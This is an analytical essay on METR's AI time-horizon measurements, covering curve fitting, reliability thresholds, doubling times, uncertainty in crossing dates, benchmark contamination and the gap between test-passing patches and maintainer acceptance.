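The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its two ends can't bend separately. When an agent fails a few tasks that, according to the curve, it was almost certain to pass, the best fit becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This altered agent was strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Similarly,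 doing better on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

This doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.5's result, since the same change to the short tasks made little difference to the 50% horizon of any other model. Errors in the human times probably contributed. METR estimates that four in five of its researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true value, and the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. METR's attempt to correct for this barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's by about a third.

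METR also tried giving every model the same slope. Of all the curves it tried, this one best predicted the results on tasks left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also did better than METR's usual method on nearly every measure they used. A shared slope fixes the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons at a little over five. Its success means that the slopes METR fits to individual models contain more noise than information, at least with a suite of this size, but it doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope.

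So the conversion into months is reasonable if the scorer uses a ratio of five or six and ignores the latest model's own ratio. But if the 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon divided by five, it adds no separate evidence, and the 80% crossing date is just the 50% date plus a fixed number of doubling times.

### Seven months, four months and faster

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against each model's release date. The original paper of March 2025 covers models from GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, to OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the current version. It reports a doubling time of 207 days, usually quoted as "seven months".

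In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old suite, so part of the acceleration came from the change of tasks. Estimates for older models fell, with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 going from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates for recent models rose, by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon became 214 minutes. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was almost unchanged at 196 days, although METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

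A change of task suite can also move the date when a model first passes a given horizon, even without a new model. On the old tasks, GPT-5 was the first model with a 50% horizon above two hours, which puts the crossing in August 2025. On the new tasks, o3 scored 121 minutes, which moves the crossing to April, when o3 was released. Because the two editions of the suite put the two-hour crossing four months apart, the record of a forecast should include the edition as well as the date.

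METR changed its figures again in March 2026, after finding that its software applied a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Under the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, the longest of any model METR had measured by that month. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

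The update of 20 November 2026 extends the scale with more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's account, reports that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues write in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks make it possible to study horizons that the old suite could not reach, but a growth rate should come from a single suite. Comparing a 2025 horizon from one edition with a late 2026 horizon from another mixes progress by the models with changes in the tasks.

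Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and found that it rises steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but their finding makes forecasts of when a horizon will pass ten minutes less reliable, because a small improvement in a model can move its horizon across most of the 2-to-30-minute range. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 were both in that range.

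### Choosing between the thresholds

The 50% horizon is closer to a direct measurement than the 80% horizon. METR fits the 50% horizon and the slope of the curve directly, and the 80% horizon depends on both. METR found that reasonable changes to the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% but can raise their 80% horizons by as much as 100%. The METR note describes the 80% figure as originally "kind of an afterthought".

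People have disagreed about what the 80% horizon refers to. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all those of that length. The two horizons differ because some tasks are far harder than their length suggests, and these lower the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the analysis gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for the typical task and about 5 minutes for the random one, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

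The post's author first argued that METR was reporting the typical version and so overstated reliability by a factor of ten. Someone on METR's side replied that its curve includes every trial at each length, which puts it closer to the random-task version, and the post's author accepted that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had also built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, partly because the two analyses differed in how they handled tasks whose human times were only estimates. The two definitions give exactly the same 50% horizon, so none of this affects it.

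The 50% horizon also suits work that a person can check in seconds, for instance by running a test that was failing before. An agent that succeeds half the time saves a lot of labour on such work, and its failures waste little time. Since an agent that fails a task will usually fail it again, the sensible policy is to try once or twice and then do the job by hand.

Checking often takes longer than that, and then the 80% horizon is closer to what people mean when they say they can hand work over. An 80% success rate is still too low for delegating without checking. If a job requires five such tasks to succeed and failures are independent, it succeeds only about a third of the time. According to the METR note, some jobs where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. METR's data can't show when agents will reach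 that rate.

Both thresholds are also arguably arbitrary, because people fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring agents against the success rate of METR's own human testers, and finds that a horizon defined this way has grown much more steeply than the usual one. The human results give this proposal some support. Contractors succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or 51%, so an 80% threshold holds agents to a higher standard than METR's paid professionals met. But the contractors were working in an unfamiliar setting, and some of their failures had little to do with the task. An employee who gets stuck can usually return to the job the next day or ask a colleague, and is expected to finish it. The human success rate is the fair standard for a forecast that agents will match a contractor on a fixed test, but a forecast that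 people will delegate their work to agents needs the 80% threshold, even though METR can measure horizons less well at that level.

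## How uncertain a benchmark's crossing date is

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes on METR's first task suite and 60 minutes on the second. A strict scorer of the hypothetical forecast about one-hour tasks would therefore date the crossing to February 2025 on the second suite and to April, when OpenAI released o3, on the first. But METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the second suite runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the four-minute difference is well within the measurement error. A crossing date needs an error range, just as a horizon does.

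### From hours to months

If the time horizon doubles every D months and a measured horizon is wrong by a factor k, the crossing date is wrong by

date error = D × log2(k)

If a model's true horizon is half the measured one, agents reach the forecast length one doubling time later than the chart suggests. If it is twice the measured one, they reach it one doubling time earlier. A fivefold error is worth 2.3 doubling times. At METR's doubling times:

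| Doubling time | Horizon wrong by a factor of 2 | Horizon wrong by a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 6.4 months | 15 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 4.3 months | 10 months |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.9 months | 6.8 months |

When progress is faster, the same error in a time horizon shifts the crossing date by fewer months. The formula assumes smooth growth, but the record rises only when a company releases a better model, so the results are accurate to within a month or two at best. The conversions below use the 131-day doubling time, which suits crossings in 2025.

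### What the published intervals cover

METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random set of task families from its suite, allowing repeats, then does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to that sample, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR included. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

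A scorer can read a date range straight from these intervals, without the formula. These are four models that set or approached records on Time Horizon 1.1:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
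| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h to 66 h |

Suppose the forecast is about four-hour tasks. GPT-5 is the first of the four whose interval includes four hours, Opus 4.5 is the first whose central estimate exceeds it, and Opus 4.6 is the first whose whole interval lies above it. The best single date is November 2025, but anything from August 2025 to February 2026 is consistent with the data. (The first three rows predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even the full 20% would leave Opus 4.5 a little above four hours.)

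These intervals leave out some sources of error, such as the software that runs the agents, which has some effect on the horizon. When METR gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same tasks on its old and new systems, the horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, enough to move a crossing date by just under two months. The two systems agreed closely on the enlarged task suite.

METR and ErnestScribbler have both estimated what other choices would do to the 50% horizon:

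| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the success curve | recent models fall by up to 35% | up to 3 months later |
| Random noise in human times | top models fall by about 30%, though 0 to 60% is possible | about 2 months later, possibly 6 |
| Counting failed human attempts | rises by 28 to 47% | 1.5 to 2.5 months earlier |
| Human times all too long or too short, by as much as individuals differ | changes by a factor of 2.3 either way | 5 months either way |

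Adding these up would be a mistake. METR found that correcting for noise cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% under the usual curve but by only 6% when all models shared one slope, and the two corrected horizons were within 15 minutes of each other. The shared slope had already removed most of the distortion. Counting failed attempts also shifts the estimate in the opposite direction from the two rows above it.

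### Where the tasks run out

A task suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure them well. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The interval is that wide mostly because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's limit lay, though Aigazine took the width as a sign of how variable long AI work is. Two weeks later METR corrected the estimate to 12 hours, which moves a crossing date by only about five weeks, but the corrected interval still spans a factor of twelve.

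Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that those tasks reveal almost nothing more about it. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. When the random redraws leave out some of the few long tasks that the model fails, the fitted curve drops to 50% somewhere beyond the longest task. This is how the upper limit reaches 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task the model attempted.

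Taken alone, that upper limit would imply that agents passed 12 hours in the spring of 2025, about ten months before Opus 4.6 came out. But o3 had the longest horizon of any model that spring, and the upper end of its interval was 3 hours 21 minutes. The earlier models rule out most of the range that the saturated measurement leaves open, which is a good reason to estimate dates from several models' intervals instead of applying the formula to one.

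Benchmark saturation makes some forecasts impossible to score. Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. All three figures fall within Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

In May 2026, METR warned about readings above 16 hours. About a month earlier, Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, had suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asks for ones of 16 hours to five days. METR's November 2026 update adds longer tasks, which raise the ceiling, but it is not clear by how much, because METR has only estimated how long people need for at least some of them. A figure above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 is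 still as unreliable as it was in May, and a scorer who wants to use one needs the model's result on the newer tasks.

### How long the tasks take people

Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only 5 of them. In the first edition, it measured times for 6 of 14, so the suite now has more long tasks but relies more heavily on estimates for their lengths. Nguyen and Fithian find that experts estimated the length of 29% of tasks across the whole suite, usually because nobody attempted the task or too few people succeeded.

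Measured times are noisy too. METR estimates that four in five attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a typical task has about four attempts. One check counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and left some of them above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons.

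ErnestScribbler's reanalysis from the end of November 2026 dropped METR's assumption that each task's human time is known exactly. Accounting for the uncertainty in those times from few attempts, failed attempts and guesses widened the models' intervals by only 14%. Random errors partly cancel, because some tasks' times are overestimated and others underestimated.

An error shared by all the tasks doesn't average out. If METR's contractors were faster or slower than the people a forecaster had in mind, by about as much as one contractor differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time would hardly change, though, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. This is why ErnestScribbler's doubling times barely moved.

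An error that grows with task length can distort the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have had stronger people attempt its harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data needed to check. If so, a task that would take a typical contractor ten hours might be listed in the suite as a six-hour task. The best models' horizons would then be underestimated, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. Systematic errors in the estimated times of long tasks could also make measured growth either too fast or too slow.

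The accuracy of a growth-rate forecast also depends on the edition of the suite. Ngo's 2023 guess implies a doubling every 165 days, which is exactly METR's figure for models since 2023 on the old suite. On the new suite, the figure is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, so Ngo's rate is slightly too slow.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures agents against the reliability of METR's own testers, which changes the growth rate much more. The horizon then doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period.

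### Short tasks

A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026, causes a separate problem for forecasts about tasks of a few minutes. They found it by replacing METR's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They fitted one spline for all 26 models and allowed it to bend but not fall.

The fuller version also uses item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together from the record of who got what right. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends partly on how long it takes a human, partly on its family of similar tasks, and partly on something specific to the task. The method also accounts for the fact that a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way.

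To check the result, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group from the other four. Both versions beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new horizons for six of these models differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the dates for tasks of an hour or more.

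The reason is the flat stretch, which makes horizons in that range hard to pin down but is less of a problem for dates. Agents become able to do 3-minute and 25-minute tasks at about the same time, so the formula exaggerates the date error there. A horizon measured as 5 minutes that should have been 25 does not shift the date by ten months. It also matters less whether a forecaster meant five-minute or twenty-minute tasks, at least if the forecast is about software. Nobody has shown that this holds for ten-minute office tasks.

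Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability score without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. They take this to mean that METR's chart may actually show ability, with minutes as a slightly misleading label. They also warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which METR's straight line would not show.

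### Training towards the tasks

All of this assumes that a model's results on METR's tasks are typical of its results on similar work. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, argues that they may not be. Horizons rose that year from one hour to four, and the first suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Because the topic of each task is public, a lab could train its models on closely related work, and might do so unintentionally.

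The small number of tasks is a problem even if nobody games the benchmark. Suppose a model either always passes or always fails each of 14 tasks and passes about half of them. Its success rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. On a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, 13 points correspond to roughly a twofold change in task length, or four months in the crossing date. METR's estimates are more precise than that because it also fits its curve to shorter and longer tasks.

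One commenter on the post accepts that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argues that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other sets of tasks. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it gives less support to a crossing date. METR found that time horizons in other domains grew similarly but differed in length, and a forecast of when agents will handle one-hour or four-hour tasks depends on that length.

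METR later tested part of the charge by recalculating horizons without the public tasks. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench, although METR asks developers not to train on them. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5 to 10%, which would move a crossing date by less than a month. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would move a date by about three months.

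Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of its problems, which involves training a small chat model, while Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On another, which involves making a program run a model faster, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, and RE-Bench consists of such problems. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

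That evidence makes outright copying unlikely, at least for the models METR tested. It can't rule out the subtler possibility, because the private tasks cover much the same topics as the public ones, and a lab that trains heavily on automatically graded software problems would improve on both. The crossing date still stands if the forecast was that agents would do tidy software tasks of a given length, since a model trained to do them can do them. For a forecast about software work in general, the date is probably too early, by an amount that can't be estimated from METR's data.

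### When a verdict is too close to call

The scorer uses one edition of the suite to find the crossing range. The range starts on the release date of the first model whose interval includes the forecast length, and ends on the release date of the first model whose entire interval lies above that length. A forecast dated before the range was too early, one dated after it was too late, and one dated within it is too close to call.

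METR's intervals leave out shared errors in human times, so a scorer should extend the range by 1.2 doubling times at each end, about five months at the 2025 pace, unless the forecast was about METR's tasks specifically. For a quick check with only a central estimate, the two errors can be treated as independent and combined:

√(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.6 doubling times

The choice of tasks makes a time horizon uncertain by a factor of two, or 1 doubling, and the human times make it uncertain by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Added in quadrature, these come to about 1.6 doublings, which is nearly seven months at a doubling time of 131 days and about ten months at 196 days. If the measured crossing date is closer than that to the forecast date, it can't show whether the crossing came before or after the forecast date. On Time Horizon 1.1, a reading above 16 hours can show only that the model has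 passed lengths below the bottom of the reading's confidence interval.

The invented forecast was that agents would do one-hour software tasks by the end of 2025. At 50% reliability, o3's whole interval was above an hour in April 2025. Allowing five more months for the human times puts the latest crossing date in September, so the forecast was still too late. At 80% reliability, the ratio between the two horizons suggests a crossing around November 2025, and Opus 4.6 had certainly been measured above an hour by February 2026. Both dates are within two months of the deadline, and METR found that a different choice of curve can double a recent model's 80% horizon, which would move the crossing four months earlier. At 80% reliability, a scorer therefore can't say whether the forecast was too early or too late.

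## Counting success when people, not tests, judge the work

A test program can check only what someone thought of in advance, and much of what makes ordinary work hard is not in the instructions. A developer fixing a bug may need to know that another team relies on the odd behaviour, or that the project wants every change documented in a particular format. Kwa and colleagues call this "context", information that experienced employees use but that is missing from the task description and unknown to most outside experts. Their example is a maintainer who guesses the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same package, and who knows the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough fix.

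Tasks that depend heavily on such things are messy. METR's suite is fairly tidy, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. A program scores every task, so none can be very open-ended. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly or penalise a single mistake, and its environment rarely changes except through its own actions.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes during the work. Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. Transcripts of failed runs also showed that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback on their progress or had to look for information. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. If that holds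 generally, messiness delays the dates when models reach a given time horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. These results can't settle whether it does hold, because a program can score even the messiest task in the suite.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Kwa and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on issues (bug reports or requests for changes) that nobody had tidied up. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six. The description of one issue was little more than a note that a piece of statistical code failed to reweight runs. The repository's maintainers scored the results by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's change. A change scored 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 if it needed minor repairs before they could adopt it, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, and 1 if they could adopt it as it stood. OpenAI's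 o1 averaged more than 0.8 on two of the six issues, but no model averaged more than 0.02 on any of the other four.

METR's contractors also tried these issues and took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents did worse than METR's curves predict for tasks of the maintainers' length, but about as well as the curves predict for tasks of the contractors' length. So part of the apparent penalty for real work comes from measuring task length by the maintainers' time instead of the contractors'. If a forecast is about tasks that take a maintainer an hour, a factor of 5 to 18 delays the date when agents reach that length by 10 to 18 months, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. This estimate is weak because it rests on five issues from one repository.

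### Work that passes the tests

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers scored the same work in two ways, first by running tests and then by reading the code. They used 18 issues from two projects in the 2025 developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

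Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on each issue alone, in a copy of the project that METR had already set up, and never saw the tests. After METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub, the pass rate was 38%, give or take 19 percentage points. That is close to the rate expected from the model's one-hour time horizon, so passing the tests was not unusually hard on these issues.

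METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues, having run out of time for the other three. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None was good enough for the project to adopt without more work, and each had at least three of five kinds of fault:

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
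| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Except for the fault in the first row, the faults are about as common in attempts that passed as in those that failed. In this small sample, passing is weak evidence that the rest of the work is sound.

One request was for a function that cuts a section out of a piece of text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version did exactly what the human's did, but it was longer, ignored an existing library function that would have done part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR's reviewer thought a person could fix it in 15 minutes. In another case, the agent's function returned the list it had worked through, while the human's returned nothing. The request didn't specify either behavior, the tests didn't check for it, and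 the reviewer wasn't sure which was right.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each of the 15 attempts, and 26 minutes to repair each one that had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. Both repair times are rough guesses by people who did not write the original code.

"None out of 15" also leaves the agent's true acceptance rate uncertain. If that rate were 18%, METR would still see no acceptable work in 15 attempts about one time in twenty. The four changes that passed the tests are even weaker evidence. If maintainers would accept half of all such changes, they would still reject four in a row one time in sixteen.

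Acceptance grading is also strict because one serious fault is enough to get a submission rejected. Suppose a change has to meet five requirements, and an agent meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, people accept 3% of its changes. At 80% they accept 33%, and at 95% they accept 77%. Acceptance can therefore stay near zero for a long time while every skill improves, and then climb quickly.

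METR lists reasons why this result may not carry over to other work. Both projects are large and mature, with high standards that many software jobs don't require. The researchers chose issues that came with good tests, and these issues may be better specified than most. They also gave the agent only basic tools and spent a few hours on its instructions, so a better setup might close some of the gap.

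### What maintainers accept

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison, this time with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 public software projects, which counts an agent's fix, or patch, as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR recruited two maintainers from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues.

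The four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not say which patches came from people and which from AI. The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason. They worked without the automatic checks they would normally run, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. In the August comparison, all four attempts that passed were missing tests.

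Almost all the patches the maintainers read had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted patches that failed them as rejected. That would be unfair if good patches often failed, so the maintainers also read 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. A valid fix had failed the tests for only one of these issues.

Reviewers can also be too strict, or simply inconsistent. To measure this, METR sent the maintainers 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

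corrected rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its corrected rate is therefore 50%. The division gives the true share of good patches if maintainers reject about a third of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the corrected rate overstates the share that are good.

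The human patches had advantages too. Their authors could usually revise them after reviewers commented, while each agent had one attempt. A maintainer might also recognise a change that the project had adopted.

Even after the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 did barely better overall, though many of its failures were only code quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

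METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons, using SWE-bench's estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code:

| Model | 50% horizon, judged by tests | 50% horizon, judged by maintainers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
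| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6 |

People usually quote the last pair. METR calls the gap roughly sevenfold, though the rounded figures give a factor of about six. These horizons are on a different scale from METR's usual ones, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours on METR's own suite. SWE-bench groups its issues into broad time bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and has few long or very short ones, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to get some of these figures. Of its findings here, METR is most confident that a large gap exists.

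### Inconsistent judges and small repairs

Maintainers are an imperfect yardstick, since they rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had adopted. But their strictness and noise account for only about three tenths of the gap between acceptance rates and test scores. Acceptance rates are 35 points below test scores without the correction and 24 points below with it.

METR also asked the maintainers to rate, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and 85% of them scored at least 80%, which suggests that many rejections of human work were a matter of taste about the final details. METR then counted as a success any patch that passed the tests and scored at least 80%. The models still scored about half as well as the tests suggested. So, by the maintainers' ratings, the agents' patches mostly weren't failing over trivial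 details.

The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a real change can be too strict, because they were written to check that change and not every valid solution. METR's check of 27 issues suggests that this was uncommon in its sample. Contamination, which means that benchmark material has entered a model's training data, could be more serious. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended a replacement. A model that remembered the original fix would pass the tests and probably satisfy the maintainers too, so contamination would tend to make both horizons too long.

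The other half of the reply is that a person can often repair rejected work quickly. METR raises this point against its own result. It doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. An agent given a reviewer's comments and a second attempt, as people usually are, would surely do better than the table shows.

Whether repair time matters for a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. If the forecast was that agents would do one-hour tasks without help, a patch that needs 26 minutes of someone's attention is a failure. If it was that people would save time by using agents, the repair only reduces the time saved. METR's August estimates put the average repair at 42 minutes, including attempts that didn't work, against 78 minutes for doing the job by hand. An agent would therefore save time on average if explaining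 the job and reading the result took less than 36 minutes. The developer trial found that AI tools of the same period slowed developers down, so in practice those steps may have taken at least that long.

Open-source projects could also change what they accept as agents write and review more of the code, according to METR. To compare scores over time, scorers should record when the reviews took place, just as they would record the version of a task suite.

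### From a factor of six to months

A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings. At METR's three doubling times, that is a delay of about 17 months (196 days), 11 months (131 days) or seven and a half months (89 days). With METR's rounded factor of seven, the delays are up to a month and a half longer.

The invented forecast was that AI agents would complete one-hour software tasks by the end of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that length on the tests in February 2025. Adding the delays moves the date to July 2026, January 2026 or October 2025, which makes the forecast seven months too early, about right or slightly too late, depending only on the doubling time. The calculation also assumes that the factor from SWE-bench applies to METR's own tasks, which have no maintainers to review the work.

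Nobody has measured well how fast the time horizon grows when maintainers judge the work, which is the rate that matters. That horizon rose from 2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two doublings in about 15 months. But GPT-5, released less than two months before Sonnet 4.5, was still at 2 minutes.

A scorer can avoid choosing a rate by reading from the table when models crossed a given horizon. On SWE-bench's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a half-hour horizon in February 2025. When maintainers judged the work, no model in the study had come near half an hour by late September. The delay was therefore at least seven months, and probably much longer, since 8 minutes is almost two doublings short of 30.

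The table doesn't show whether the factor is constant. It goes from 2 to 20, then down to 6, with no clear direction. The gap between test scores and acceptance widened by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the figure fell to 4.1 (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. The gap widened on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed on scikit-learn. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling times (tests minus maintainers) runs from −158 to +2 months, which METR considers too wide to take seriously.

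Even if the factor stays constant, it amounts to fewer months of delay as agents improve faster, because 2.6 doublings take less time. If the factor is also shrinking, forecasts that look much too early when people judge the work may turn out to be only slightly early. The maintainer study can't test whether the factor is shrinking because its newest model dates from September 2025. The evidence for 2026 comes from tests of whole pieces of work.

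### Whole pieces of work

An issue in a code repository at least describes what someone wants, but in the evaluation-design task that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, the agent has to decide for itself what is worth building. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both judgments can be true if a design can be competent without being one that a researcher would want to run. A scorer would therefore say either that models crossed the bar in autumn 2026 or that they have not crossed it yet, depending on which judgment counts as success.

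Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments. The task probably uses the same set of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in a pre-release evaluation in September.

METR's other evaluations of Anthropic's models in 2026 show a similar split. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to aim for and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was not certain.

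One likely reason for the split is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run some code, and hard when nobody can define success or when finding out whether an attempt succeeded takes months. METR's 2025 comparison raised the possibility that language models will become good enough judges of messy work for companies to use their ratings as the reward, which could close the gap between tests and human judgment. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America, so it may be a while before anyone knows whether this is happening.

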